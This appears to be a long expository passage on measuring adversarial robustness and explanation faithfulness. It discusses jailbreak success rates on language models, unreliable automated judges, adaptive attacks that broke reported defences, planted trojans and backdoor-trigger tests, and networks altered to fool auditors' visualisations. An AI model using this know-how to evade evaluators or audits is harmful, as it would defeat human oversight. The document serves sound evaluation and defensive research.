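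If an attack turns a horse into what everyone sees as a deer, the benchmark still counts "deer" as an error. The formula for worst-case loss keeps the original label y for every change within ε, but at 8/255 that label is sometimes wrong. A network with 100% robust accuracy would therefore have to label some pictures differently from how people see them. A certificate has the same problem if it covers such a picture.

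| | All 10,000 images | 9,273 valid images |
|---|---|---|
| Best network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| People (estimate) | 90.46% | 96.46% |
| Difference in points | 16.75 | 16.97 |

The network is 26 points short of a perfect score but about 17 points behind people (16 if one subtracts the rounded figures). More than a third of the apparent shortfall comes from images that people also get wrong.

The estimate that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their label is the human error rate of 9.54%, whereas the 727 invalid images are 7.3% of the test set. People also make mistakes without any attack. Their accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the unaltered versions, which implies that they mislabelled more than a tenth of the unaltered versions. The sample was also very small, with only three people, all from the team that trained the network. Nobody checked the assumption that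 they would label the other 7,371 images correctly. If they wouldn't, the network is even closer to human accuracy. The share of invalid images is therefore uncertain, but some can be seen in the published examples.

This fault in the benchmark probably mattered little when networks were weaker. A robust network relies more on features that people can see, so an attack has to alter those features. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work that found attacked images fool people more often when the attacker used a robust network to make them. As networks improve, a larger share of their remaining "errors" will be on images that also fool people.

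The robust accuracy was 73.71% before and after the human study, but the study gave people a good reason to interpret it differently. This supports the case for having evaluators examine failures. The number is still useful, because the researchers examined the failures only because a fitted curve had levelled off in a strange place, and they responded by removing the invalid images and counting again.

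### Small changes and real attackers

Removing invalid images doesn't settle the larger question of whether anyone would attack a system this way. Justin Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2018 that real attackers rarely have to keep their changes small. Limiting the size of the changes makes sense if somebody will compare the altered input with the original, but usually nobody has the original. A spammer can write a completely new email, and someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a bag.

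The usual reply is that a network which fails the simple case will also fail harder ones. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe robustness to small changes as necessary but not sufficient for robustness in general. This reasoning holds if the real attacker can make every change the test allows and others too, because that larger set of changes includes every failure the test can find.

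Passing a small-distance test is not a minimum requirement if the real attacker has different powers rather than greater ones. The linear classifier with weights 3, −1 and 2 fails a test at a budget of 0.3, since changes of 0.2 are enough to flip its answer. But a real attacker who can't change the first feature needs changes of 0.4, more than the budget allows, so the classifier is safe from that attacker. The PDF attacker who could add keywords but not remove them was restricted in a similar way. For images, the test is a minimum requirement only against attackers who control every pixel, and an attacker with a printed sticker controls only some of them.

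Whether robustness to one kind of change carries over to another therefore has to be tested by experiment, and there are fewer such experiments than one would expect after ten years of work on small changes. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, cite studies suggesting that image defences that do well against small changes may still fail against simple colour changes, bad weather and printed patches.

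The results for random changes are more encouraging. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, trained 229 networks on seven datasets and measured both accuracy under attack and probabilistic robustness, the probability that a random change within the budget leaves the prediction correct. Adversarial training usually improved both, and in most cases it raised probabilistic robustness more than methods designed for that purpose. Those methods were more accurate on unaltered images but less robust to attack.

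PRBench shows that robustness to the worst change in a region carries over to typical changes in it. This follows partly from the definitions, since a network that withstands the worst change also withstands every random one. The reverse doesn't hold, because a network that fails on one change in a million scores 99.9999% on random changes and zero under a perfect attack. The result still isn't trivial, because adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy and could have lowered accuracy under random changes too. But it applies only inside one region, and fog and stickers are outside it.

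### No fixed set of changes for language models

Evaluators of large language models can't agree on a region of allowed inputs. For an image classifier, replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog isn't an attack, because the correct answer changes too. The perturbation budget roughly holds the correct answer fixed. Developers of a language model want it never to give instructions for building a bomb, whatever the input, so there is no original input for the attacker to stay close to.

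Rando and colleagues conclude that an attacker's options have no meaningful bounds. Any text might work as an attack, over any number of turns, and people who have the model's weights can also train it further. Yet not every harmful output reveals a weakness. Someone who pastes in a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it learns nothing new. Researchers have no general rule for which inputs should count as attacks.

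Evaluators of language models also lose a useful check on the attack. With image classifiers, they can remove the budget and see whether the attack still fails. Schwinn and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that automated attacks on language models often failed even with no limits, while people found successful attacks by hand. A low success rate could therefore mean either that the model is robust or that the search was poor.

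### What an attack success rate counts

The usual measure for language models is the attack success rate. This is typically the share of forbidden requests for which at least one counted attempt got a harmful answer, rather than the share of attacks that work, as most people would assume. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show how much the rate depends on the number of attempts counted. They liken attack success rates to survival rates in medicine, where nobody would compare two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

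A published comparison of two attack methods came close to doing that. It reported success rates of 89% and 31% on the same model. For the method with 31%, the researchers generated one answer per request. For the method with 89%, they generated 392 answers and judged the one that looked most harmful. If each answer has a probability p of being harmful and the answers are independent, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

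1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 1% and K = 392, that is 98%. The method with 89% may still be better, but these figures can't show that it is.

Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 requests to an older model, Llama 2, without any attack. They collected 50 answers to each request, using a setting that makes answers more varied, and at least one answer counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. An earlier study of 17 attack methods reported an 88% success rate for the best method on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of the attacks' apparent success could have come from trying many times.

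Some of those requests weren't harmful. The earlier study's highest success rates on two of OpenAI's models, over 80%, were for requests about political activities. When Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in that category, they found only one where complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline and two were harmless. As with the invalid images, the benchmark counts failures where a person would see none.

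### Judges that make mistakes

An image classifier's answer either matches the label or doesn't. Somebody has to read a language model's answer to decide whether it is harmful, and because attacks produce thousands of answers, evaluators usually leave this to another language model, the judge. If the true success rate is α, the judge on average reports

T · α + F · (1 − α)

where T is the share of harmful answers that it flags and F is the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake.

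Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both have a true attack success rate of 50%. The judge is 80% accurate on each but makes different errors. If it flags 90% of one system's harmful answers and 30% of its harmless ones, the measured rate is 0.45 + 0.15 = 60%. If it flags 76% and 16% for the other system, the measured rate is 0.38 + 0.08 = 46%. The two systems are equally vulnerable but their measured rates differ by 14 points, and checking the judge's overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem.

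Judges may do much worse than 80% on the answers that matter. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 answers that four smaller models gave under attack. Four widely used judges were on average only slightly better than chance on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers for each combination of model and attack. Combining judges didn't help much, because they tended to make the same mistakes.

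People labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, so the sample contained few plain refusals, which any judge should recognise. The near-chance accuracy therefore applies to flagged answers rather than to all answers. Flagged answers determine the success rate, since an attack gets credit only for them.

Correcting for the judge's errors can greatly change how attacks rank. *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplies each success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are really harmful. A reported rate of 90% with a precision of 30% becomes 27%. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported rate had the lowest corrected one. That attack tries up to 10,000 variations of each request, which gives the judge many chances to be wrong. If a judge falsely flags one harmless answer in a thousand, the chance of at least one false success in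 10,000 independent harmless answers is 99.995%. The corrected rates are only rough, because the paper's counts and percentages are inconsistent about how many of the flagged answers were harmful.

Human labels also depend on the definition of harm. In this experiment, people labelled an answer as harmful if the model attempted to comply, even if the instructions would never have worked. An evaluator concerned with whether someone could build a bomb from the answer would count fewer successful attacks.

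### Simpler tests or realistic ones

Rando and colleagues argue that research on attacks against language models is failing to make measurable progress because its problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the corresponding problem for images, which is still unsolved. They accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average but see hardly any improvement in the worst case. They want researchers to say which of two purposes a study serves. One is to show that someone can get a real product to do something dangerous, which is valuable even without a success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues likewise describe such findings as existence proofs. The other is to measure progress, which Rando and colleagues think researchers should do on a smaller, well-defined problem.

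As examples of smaller problems, Schwinn and colleagues suggest testing whether an attack makes a model produce slurs, which a simple program can detect without a judge. Researchers could also train a model to withhold a secret key unless the input contains a hidden trigger, then test whether an attack can extract the key. Because the trigger exists, an attack that fails has missed an input that would work.

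Schwinn and colleagues themselves raise the objection that simplified tests may widen the gap between research and real threats. A deployed product has filters and monitoring as well as a model, and attackers look for weaknesses in how these parts work together. For this reason, some researchers welcome the lack of a fixed attack budget, which they take to mean that the field has stopped studying toy problems.

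The hidden key would be an excellent test of attacks because, as with networks that have proven bounds, the evaluator knows what a perfect attack would achieve. But it would be a poor way to judge whether a chatbot is safe to release, because nobody knows how finding a trigger relates to obtaining dangerous advice. *A Coin Flip for Safety* makes the same trade-off by proposing a benchmark of the 41 requests on which judges do best. This raises the judges' average accuracy to 70%, but it leaves out the requests whose harm is hardest to recognise, and some of those may matter most.

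### Counting what an attack costs

Another proposal keeps the realistic attacks and changes what the evaluator measures. If an attack succeeds against one model on the first attempt and against another on the tenth, its success rate after ten attempts is 100% for both. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) instead plot the success rate against the computation an attack has used. The curve resembles that of robust accuracy against ε, with computation as the budget.

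They tested ten models of up to 8 billion weights against three attacks, allowing each attack up to ten tries per request. One attack searches with the model's gradients, one has a second language model rewrite the request, and one uses ready-made templates. The table gives the success rate after ten tries. The figure in brackets is the average computation per request, in trillions of operations, at which half the requests had succeeded.

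| Model | Gradient search | Rewriting | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 99% (20) | 99% (16) | 99% (8) |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 73% (400) | 97% (39) | 94% (23) |
| Qwen3, 4 billion weights | 36% (never) | 98% (31) | 86% (21) |
| The same with extra safety training | 67% (189) | 75% (45) | 83% (25) |

The gradient search took 20 times as much effort on the largest Qwen2.5 model as on the smallest, while the templates took only 2.8 times as much. An evaluator who used only the gradient search would call the larger model much safer, but a sensible attacker would use the templates, which still succeed 94% of the time.

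The last two rows are also evidence about whether robustness carries over from one kind of attack to another. The safety training used adversarial requests in ordinary language. It helped against rewriting, made little difference against the templates and nearly doubled the success rate of the gradient search, which produces strings unlike ordinary language. In the model with extra safety training, the computation the templates needed to reach a 50% success rate also differed about fivefold between harm categories, and was far lower for cybercrime than for harassment.

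Computation is only part of the effort an attack takes. Measuring it alone leaves out the hours a skilled person spends, and overstates the effort when someone finds an attack once and thousands of others copy it. Ehghaghi and colleagues also relied on an automated judge, treated all harmful answers as equally bad and ran no attacks designed against a particular defence. Their curves show how much computation these three attacks need, but the most efficient attack on each model may need less.

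### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose an evaluator makes 300 independent attempts to get a forbidden answer and none succeeds. If the true chance of success per attempt is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099

So 300 clean attempts rule out, at 95% confidence, a success rate above about 1%. They are quite compatible with a rate of 0.1%, which would produce 300 clean attempts 74% of the time. Now let someone make 1,000 independent attempts on a system with that rate. The chance that at least one succeeds is

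1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.63

A system can therefore pass the test easily and still fail more often than not against an attacker who keeps trying. Lowering the upper limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts without a failure, and even then the evaluator couldn't rule out this 63%.

Both calculations assume that every attempt has the same chance of success, which is rarely true. Suppose two requests out of ten always succeed and eight never do. The success rate is 20% for a single try and still 20% after 49 tries. If each of the ten instead succeeds 20% of the time, the single-try rate is also 20%, but the rate after 49 tries is practically 100%. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this effect. Settings that made a model's answers more varied raised its success rate for the best of 49 tries but, except at the extremes, hardly changed the rate for single tries.

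Attackers who adapt are a more serious problem. The 1% limit applies only to attempts drawn in the same way as the evaluator's. A real attacker can read each refusal, work out what triggered it and write the next attempt accordingly, so the chance of success changes as they go. Once they find something that works, they can repeat it, and their chance may then be close to 100%. Neither calculation covers this, because p is no longer constant.

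The limit can be far off, as it was for KataGo. The first attacker lost 1,000 straight games after the passing rule was in place, which by the same calculation gives an upper limit of 0.3% for its win rate. The next attacker won 97.3% of its games. Language-model defences have a similar record. Ehghaghi and colleagues recount that in a 2025 study, Nasr and colleagues designed attacks against 12 recent defences and got past them more than 90% of the time, after the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero.

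### Checking a score against failures in use

A robustness score predicts failures in use if systems that score better before release fail less often afterwards. To show this, researchers would have to record the scores of many systems in advance and then count each system's failures, using the same definition of failure for all of them and having people check the cases. They would also need to know how many attacks each system faced, because popular systems attract more attackers. The count should include failures caused by attacks invented after the scores were published. The score would also have to predict failures better than something simpler, such as ordinary accuracy or the date of release.

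Zhang and colleagues compare performance under attack with performance under random changes. Ehghaghi and colleagues compare two benchmarks, whose rankings of models agreed closely, with a rank correlation of at least 0.91. Both benchmarks used the same attacks and the same judge, so this agreement shows that the measurement is repeatable but isn't evidence about failures in use.

Rare failures would make such a study slow. Suppose attackers succeed once in 10,000 attempts on one system and twice in 10,000 on another. After 100,000 attempts on each, the expected counts are 10 and 20, but chance typically shifts the difference by about 5.5, so a twofold difference in risk might not show clearly. A million attempts on each would make the difference clear, but only a company that runs a widely used system and logs attacks on it is likely to have that many.

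For image networks, researchers could run a smaller version now. They could choose networks with similar ordinary accuracy whose robust accuracy at 8/255 is already on the leaderboard, and have a separate team attack them with stickers, lighting and camera angles. If a network with 70% robust accuracy failed as often under these attacks as one with 45%, the extra 25 points would be no reason to trust it more in a camera.

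## Whether an explanation is true of the network

An explanation can convince people and still misdescribe the network. Suppose a classifier labels a picture "lorry", and a saliency map, which marks the parts of the picture that a method credits with the output, highlights the wheels. Most people would accept that explanation, but the network may have relied on the road, and the method may have marked the wheels only because they have sharp edges. Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *EvalAttAI*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to a person, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it describes what the network's output depends on.

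People can judge whether an explanation is plausible by looking at it. Faithfulness is harder to judge because it requires comparing the explanation with what the network computes, and someone who already knew that wouldn't need the explanation. Anyone can check an explanation of the linear classifier with weights 3, −1 and 2 against those weights, but researchers have had to invent indirect tests for deep networks. Several popular kinds of explanation have failed these tests.

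### Maps that don't depend on the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, erased what a network had learned and checked whether its saliency maps changed. They replaced the weights with random values, layer by layer from the output back to the input. This removed everything the network had learned about birds, so a map explaining why it classified an image as a junco should have changed completely. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

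Plain gradients passed the test, as did GradCAM, which uses the gradients at the last convolutional layer. Randomizing the weights hardly changed the maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each ReLU, or from its combination with GradCAM. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in a picture without using any network, so a map of a bird looks like a good explanation because it shows the bird.

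In maps from methods that multiply the gradient by the input, the signs became unrelated to the original ones, but people could still make out the bird. The input affects these maps even when the weights are random. For example, with weights 3, −1 and 2 and the input (1, 0, 1), the products are 3, 0 and 2. With random weights −2, 4 and 1, they are −2, 0 and 1. The middle product is zero both times because the input is zero there. Most pixels of a handwritten digit are black, with a value of zero, so the map traces the digit whatever the weights are.

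Researchers still use the test on new methods, but they sometimes conclude too much from it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its maps changed when the weights did, and takes this as a sign that the maps mark the regions the model uses. A program that turned the weights into a meaningless pattern would also pass. The test can show that a method is unfaithful but not that it is faithful. It is still worth running because, as *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) points out, some methods that fail it had done well on other measures.

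### Attacks on explanations

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) altered images to change a network's explanation without changing its predicted label. Their attack works like PGD, but each step moves the saliency map further from the original, and they keep only altered images with the same predicted label. On 512 ImageNet photographs, changes of up to eight levels per colour value were enough to rearrange the maps. In one case, the network still labelled a lorry correctly, but the highlighted area moved to a cloud above it. Even after random changes of that size, the original and new maps shared less than 30% of their 1,000 most important pixels.

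The one-ReLU network, with the score 1 + x − 3·max(0, x − 0.1), shows how a fragile explanation can still be faithful to the network. At x = 0.09 the score is 1.09 and the slope is +1. At x = 0.11 the score is 1.08 and the slope is −2. The explanation reverses although the output barely changes, and both slopes are correct. Ghorbani and colleagues say that each of their maps likewise correctly describes the network's sensitivity at its own image, and that the sensitivity changes abruptly between the two images. Such an explanation is a poor guide to any other image, including one that looks identical.

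In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues manipulated feature visualisations by altering the network instead of the picture. A feature visualisation is made by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until a chosen unit responds as strongly as possible. Engineers treat the result as a picture of what the unit detects. The researchers added a small classifier that could tell photographs from visualisations with 99.49% accuracy, and connected it to a few other units. The output for "feather" still worked as before on photographs, but a different unit controlled it during visualisation, so the engineer saw a doughnut. By repeating this across the output layer, they could make the visualisations show any images they chose, including the Mona Lisa, while the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second method gave all 512 units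 in a layer of another network nearly the same visualisation, with no change in accuracy.

A company could use such tricks to hide something from an auditor, though Geirhos and colleagues don't know whether this will ever be a realistic threat. Their more important finding is about networks that nobody had manipulated. A good visualisation of "cat" should activate many of the same units as photographs of cats, but in these networks visualisations and photographs took largely different paths through the layers. This is good evidence against using visualisations to explain how a network handles photographs.

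Later attacks have worked against other explanation methods. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) describes work in which researchers disguised a biased classifier so that LIME and SHAP, two of the most widely used methods, made it look unbiased. The paper proposes a stability score for tabular data, which compares a record's explanation with those of realistic variations on the record. A low score is a reason to distrust an explanation, but a high score isn't enough to trust one, because an edge detector's map would also be very stable.

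### Scores that reward the wrong maps

Two common scores are meant to measure faithfulness directly. The deletion test hides the pixels that a map ranks highest and records how fast the network's confidence falls. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred picture and restores those pixels first. Both tests use pictures with missing parts, which were not in the network's training data, so its confidence may change for reasons unrelated to the map. Nielsen and colleagues found that the two tests gave contradictory results.

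Nielsen and colleagues suggest adding a faint copy of the map to the picture and measuring the loss of accuracy. This avoids removing parts of the picture, but for a gradient map it is close to an ordinary gradient attack. The score therefore tends to favour gradients, and a robust network will resist the change whether or not its map is faithful. With this method, they found that robust networks had more plausible maps but not, in general, more faithful ones. This is a reason to be cautious about the readable gradients of adversarially trained networks, although the networks they studied were trained with random noise or designed to track uncertainty, not adversarially trained.

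In *Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation Metrics Trustworthy?*, Chowdhury, Prabhushankar and colleagues (2024) designed a method, SHAPE, to fool the deletion and insertion tests. SHAPE hides random parts of a picture 6,000 times and scores each pixel by the average change in the network's output when that pixel is hidden, which is close to what the deletion test measures. On one network, SHAPE scored 0.844 for insertion (higher is better) and 0.088 for deletion (lower is better), compared with 0.687 and 0.174 for GradCAM. SHAPE beat GradCAM on all three networks and was about level with RISE, a stronger method. Yet most of SHAPE's maps were scattered blotches that people couldn't interpret.

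Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that researchers need scores that agree with human opinion. Such scores would measure plausibility, so adopting them would be a mistake if the aim is faithfulness. SHAPE's maps come from the network's responses, and Ilyas and colleagues showed that networks use patterns people can't recognise, so a faithful map might well look like blotches. The experiment better supports the conclusion that someone can design a map to score well without helping anybody understand the network.

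### What the path of an attack reveals

Some researchers look for signs of robustness in how an attack proceeds, such as how fast the loss rises, how steady the gradient's direction is and at which step the label changes. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) tests these signs on three small networks that classify pictures of clothing. One was trained ordinarily, and the other two were trained adversarially with L-infinity budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. Under an attack with a budget of 0.2, the two adversarially trained networks had robust accuracies of 8.35% and 68.24%, but their average loss curves were similar, ending at 0.388 and 0.440. Durgule concludes that the loss curve is a poor sign of robustness and that the step at which the label changes is a better one.

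The comparison is flawed because the curves come from attacks with a budget of 0.1. At that budget the two networks had similar robust accuracies, 72.98% and 75.26%, so their curves should be similar too. The timing of failures can't separate the networks by much either, because about 85% and 89% of the images they classify correctly without an attack are still classified correctly at that budget, even when the attack has three random starts. Durgule's result on gradient direction is more convincing. The average similarity between early gradients, where 1 means no change in direction, was 0.76 for one network and 0.20 for the other, although the two were almost equally robust. A steady gradient therefore seems to be a poor sign of robustness, at least in this small network.

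### Planting faults on purpose

The tests so far have no correct answer to compare an explanation with. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* provides one by planting twelve faults, called trojans, in an ImageNet classifier. The researchers trained the classifier for two more rounds on data they had tampered with, so that it learned to give a wrong label whenever a certain trigger was present. Because they chose the triggers, they know the cause of each failure and can measure how often each trigger works.

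| Type of trigger | How they planted it | Examples | How often it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Pasted a small picture into 1 in 3,000 images | A smiley makes anything a "bullfrog" | 92.0–98.0% |
| Style | Redrew 1 in 3,000 images in a new texture | Jellybean texture makes a piggy bank a "ruler" | 82.0–100% |
| Natural feature | Relabelled about 1 in 1,500 images that already contained an object | A fork makes anything a "cicada" | 30.8–42.8% |

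The researchers gave 16 saliency methods an easy version of the task, in which each method only had to mark the position of a patch already in the picture. They scored each method by the pixel-by-pixel correlation between its map and the patch's true position, and used an edge detector for comparison. Only occlusion, which covers one region at a time and records the change in output, consistently beat the edge detector. Plain gradients, LIME and three other methods beat it slightly on average. The rest, including integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation, did not. The score may underrate a map that marks only the eyes of a smiley patch, if the network recognises the patch by its eyes, but a method that can't beat an edge detector is still of little use for finding faults.

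The researchers tested nine feature synthesis tools, two of them their own. These tools had a harder task because they received no pictures containing the triggers. All but one create pictures from scratch that push the network towards the wrong label, and the other selects natural pictures that do so. For each tool, 100 people tried to identify the trigger from the pictures, choosing from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

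| Tool | How it produces pictures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TABOR | Searches for a patch, with penalties on its size | No clear success |
| Feature visualisation from wave patterns, output units | Maximises the wrong label's score | No clear success |
| Feature visualisation from wave patterns, inner units | Maximises units linked to the wrong label | No clear success |
| Feature visualisation drawn by a small network, output units | Maximises the wrong label's score | Among the best |
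| Feature visualisation drawn by a small network, inner units | Maximises units linked to the wrong label | Worse than output units |
| Adversarial patch | Adjusts a patch's pixels directly | In between |
| Feature-level patches | Adjusts numbers inside an image generator | Best existing tool |
| Feature-level patches, new version | Retrains the generator itself | Among the best |
| SNAFUE, new | Searches natural images for copy/paste attacks | Among the best |

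In *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024), people using the best of these tools chose correctly 49% of the time. If those who hadn't recognised the trigger guessed at random, only about 42% had recognised it, since 0.42 + 0.58 × 0.125 = 0.49. No tool reliably helped people find the style triggers. Showing people the pictures from all nine tools worked best overall, but the advantage over the best single tool was not statistically significant.

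### Faults that the entrants had not seen

Choosing from eight options is easier than working out a cause unaided. The 2024 competition included a better test, because the network also contained four natural-feature trojans whose triggers the organisers kept secret. Entrants knew which wrong label each trojan produced and had to name the trigger. The table gives their guesses, with the correct ones in bold.

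| Tool | "Lawn mower" (spoon) | "Drum" (carrot) | "Coho salmon" (chair) | "Punching bag" (potted plant) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNAFUE | **Spoon** | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |
| Prototype Generation | **Spoon** | **Carrot** | **Chair** | Christmas tree |
| FEUD | **Spoon** | Basket | **Chair** | **Potted plant** |
| TextCAVs | **Spoon** | **Carrot** | **Chair** | **Potted plant** |
| RFLA-Gen2 | **Wooden spoon** | **Carrot** | **Chair** | **Flowerpot** |

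Fifteen of the 20 guesses were right, which is strong evidence that these tools can reveal real causes, because nobody could have picked "carrot" as the trigger for "drum" from plausibility alone. Some of the wrong guesses are also informative. Boxing gloves often appear near punching bags, so the tool may have found a real association in the network that nobody had planted. Prototype Generation had a similar problem, in that the ordinary features of a class tended to hide the trojan. A planted fault tests whether a tool finds one particular cause, so a faithful description of a different cause counts as a miss.

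The two tools that found all four triggers, TextCAVs and RFLA-Gen2, both compare the faulty network with a clean one. *TextCAVs* (2024) describes a method that translates a word for a concept into a direction inside the network and measures how strongly a label's score responds to that direction. To find trojans automatically, the method lists the concepts that affect the faulty network more than a clean one. Engineers usually have no clean copy when the fault is natural, because the network learned the fault along with everything else.

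A method's ability to name the secret triggers also didn't guarantee that it would help ordinary people identify trojans. RFLA-Gen2 set a record for helping people identify the original twelve trojans, while TextCAVs took third place in the competition. The style triggers remained very hard to find.

### How planted faults differ from natural ones

Natural-feature trojans resemble some real faults quite closely. A network that learns to label any image containing a fork as a cicada has picked up a false association from its data, much as an ordinary classifier learns to connect forks with food. Labelling an envelope as a carton when a cat was in the image seems to be the same kind of fault.

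But *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* warns that planted associations tend to be unusually strong, so they may be much easier to find than natural faults. The researchers also chose triggers that most people would recognise, whereas many adversarial examples depend on patterns that people can't name. And all the participants knew there was a fault to find. A good result on the benchmark may therefore not carry over to an ordinary network. A bad result is more worrying, but *Red Teaming* is cautious about that too, because the study used only twelve trojans and multiple-choice questions.

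### When one counterexample is enough

People who use explanations to find failures have a good reply to most of these criticisms. They don't need the map or picture to be faithful, because they use it only to suggest guesses, which they then test on the network. Once a pasted traffic light had made the network label a bee as a "fly", the accuracy of the picture that suggested the traffic light no longer mattered, because anyone could run the network again and see the failure. On this view, an unfaithful explanation only wastes time on guesses that don't work.

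This is right about the failure, but less so about its cause. The traffic light may have worked because of its coloured circles, as the researchers thought, or because of its dark casing. An engineer has to know which in order to predict or repair the failure. It would help to test other objects that have only the circles or only the casing and count how often each kind works. There is more reason to trust an explanation if it correctly predicts failures that nobody used in forming it, and checking those predictions is a measurement.

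The reply also doesn't help when the search finds nothing. An auditor who has looked through a tool's pictures and seen nothing suspicious has no counterexample to test, so the reliability of the result depends on how often the tool finds faults that exist, which can be measured with planted faults. Suppose a tool has a 42% chance of exposing each fault, about the rate for the best tool in the 2023 study, and a network has three faults that the tool finds or misses independently. The auditor will miss all three with probability 0.58³, or about 20%, and this probability is probably higher for natural faults.

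## Explanations computed by a verifier

Suppose an engineer suspects that a classifier labels a picture "lorry" because of the wheels. A saliency map that highlights the wheels is weak evidence, but a verifier can test the idea properly. The engineer fixes the pixels that show the wheels, lets all the others vary, and asks the verifier to prove that the label stays the same. If it succeeds, the wheels are enough for the label, whereas a counterexample means the network was using something else as well. Researchers in formal explainability also use the verifier to find which pixels are enough, instead of starting from a guess.

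### Sufficient and contrastive sets

Take a function of three inputs, each either 0 or 1:

f = x₁ AND (x₂ OR x₃)

At the input (1, 1, 1), the output is 1. Fixing x₁ and x₂ at 1 guarantees that output whatever x₃ is, but fixing only one of them doesn't. The set {1, 2} is therefore a sufficient set, or abductive explanation, which means that fixing its features guarantees the prediction and dropping any of them would break the guarantee. The only other sufficient set is {1, 3}.

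A contrastive set, or contrastive explanation, is a set of features that someone could change to get a different output, where again every feature in the set is needed. One is {1}, because setting x₁ to 0 makes the output 0. The other is {2, 3}, because setting both x₂ and x₃ to 0 also makes the output 0, but setting only one of them does not. Under both definitions, a set must be minimal but need not be the smallest, so {2, 3} counts even though {1} is smaller.

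Each family of sets determines the other. The sufficient sets are the minimal sets that share a feature with every contrastive set. To share a feature with both {1} and {2, 3}, a set must contain feature 1 and either 2 or 3, so the sufficient sets are {1, 2} and {1, 3}. Conversely, the minimal sets that share a feature with both {1, 2} and {1, 3} are {1} and {2, 3}.

For any classifier, fixing a set of features guarantees the prediction exactly when the set includes at least one feature from every contrastive set. If the fixed features miss a contrastive set, an attacker can flip the prediction by changing the features in that set. Otherwise, the attacker can't change any contrastive set in full, and so can't flip the prediction.

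Researchers call this relation hitting-set duality because a hitting set shares at least one element with every set in a family. In *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) proved a generalised form that connects explanations with adversarial examples, and gave algorithms for computing each from the other. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) point out in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* that this result concerned explanations that hold across all inputs. The version for a single input, which the example illustrates, came in later work and follows from an older theorem in model-based diagnosis, the study of which faulty parts could account for a machine's behaviour.

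### A budget on the changes

So far the free features could take any value, which tends to make sufficient sets large. In the linear classifier with weights 3, −1 and 2 and a total of 1.2, a big enough change to any one feature flips the answer, so the only sufficient set contains all three. Huang and Marques-Silva therefore define distance-restricted explanations, which have to hold only for changes within a budget ε. They prove that the duality still holds under this restriction.

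The table shows how the linear classifier's sets depend on an L-infinity budget. The answer changes when the free features can together lower the total by 1.2.

| ε | Largest drop from features 1, 2 and 3 | Contrastive sets | Sufficient sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 | None | The empty set |
| 0.25 | 0.75, 0.25, 0.5 | {1, 3} | {1} and {3} |
| 0.35 | 1.05, 0.35, 0.7 | {1, 2} and {1, 3} | {1} and {2, 3} |
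| 0.5 | 1.5, 0.5, 1.0 | {1} and {2, 3} | {1, 2} and {1, 3} |

At a budget of 0.1, no allowed change flips the classifier's answer, so no features have to be held fixed and the explanation is empty. An ordinary certificate is this special case. At larger budgets, a sufficient set is a certificate against a weaker attacker who can't change the features in it. At a budget of 0.35, for example, the classifier is safe from any attacker who can't change the first feature.

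The features that an adversarial example changes always include a contrastive set, and changing the features in any contrastive set can produce an adversarial example. Attacks are still a poor way to find contrastive sets, because PGD usually changes almost every pixel when far fewer might have been enough. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes a related connection for counterfactual explanations, which show a nearby input with a different prediction. Solving the same optimisation problem can produce either a counterfactual explanation or an adversarial example.

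### Freeing one feature at a time

A simple algorithm finds a sufficient set:

1. Fix every feature at its value in the input.
2. Free one feature, so that it can vary within the budget along with any features freed earlier.
3. Ask the verifier whether the prediction can now change.
4. If the verifier proves that it can't, leave the feature free. Otherwise fix it again and add it to the explanation.
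5. Repeat from step 2 until every feature has had its turn.

One pass over the features is enough. Freeing more features can only make the prediction easier to change, so a feature that failed the test once would fail it again.

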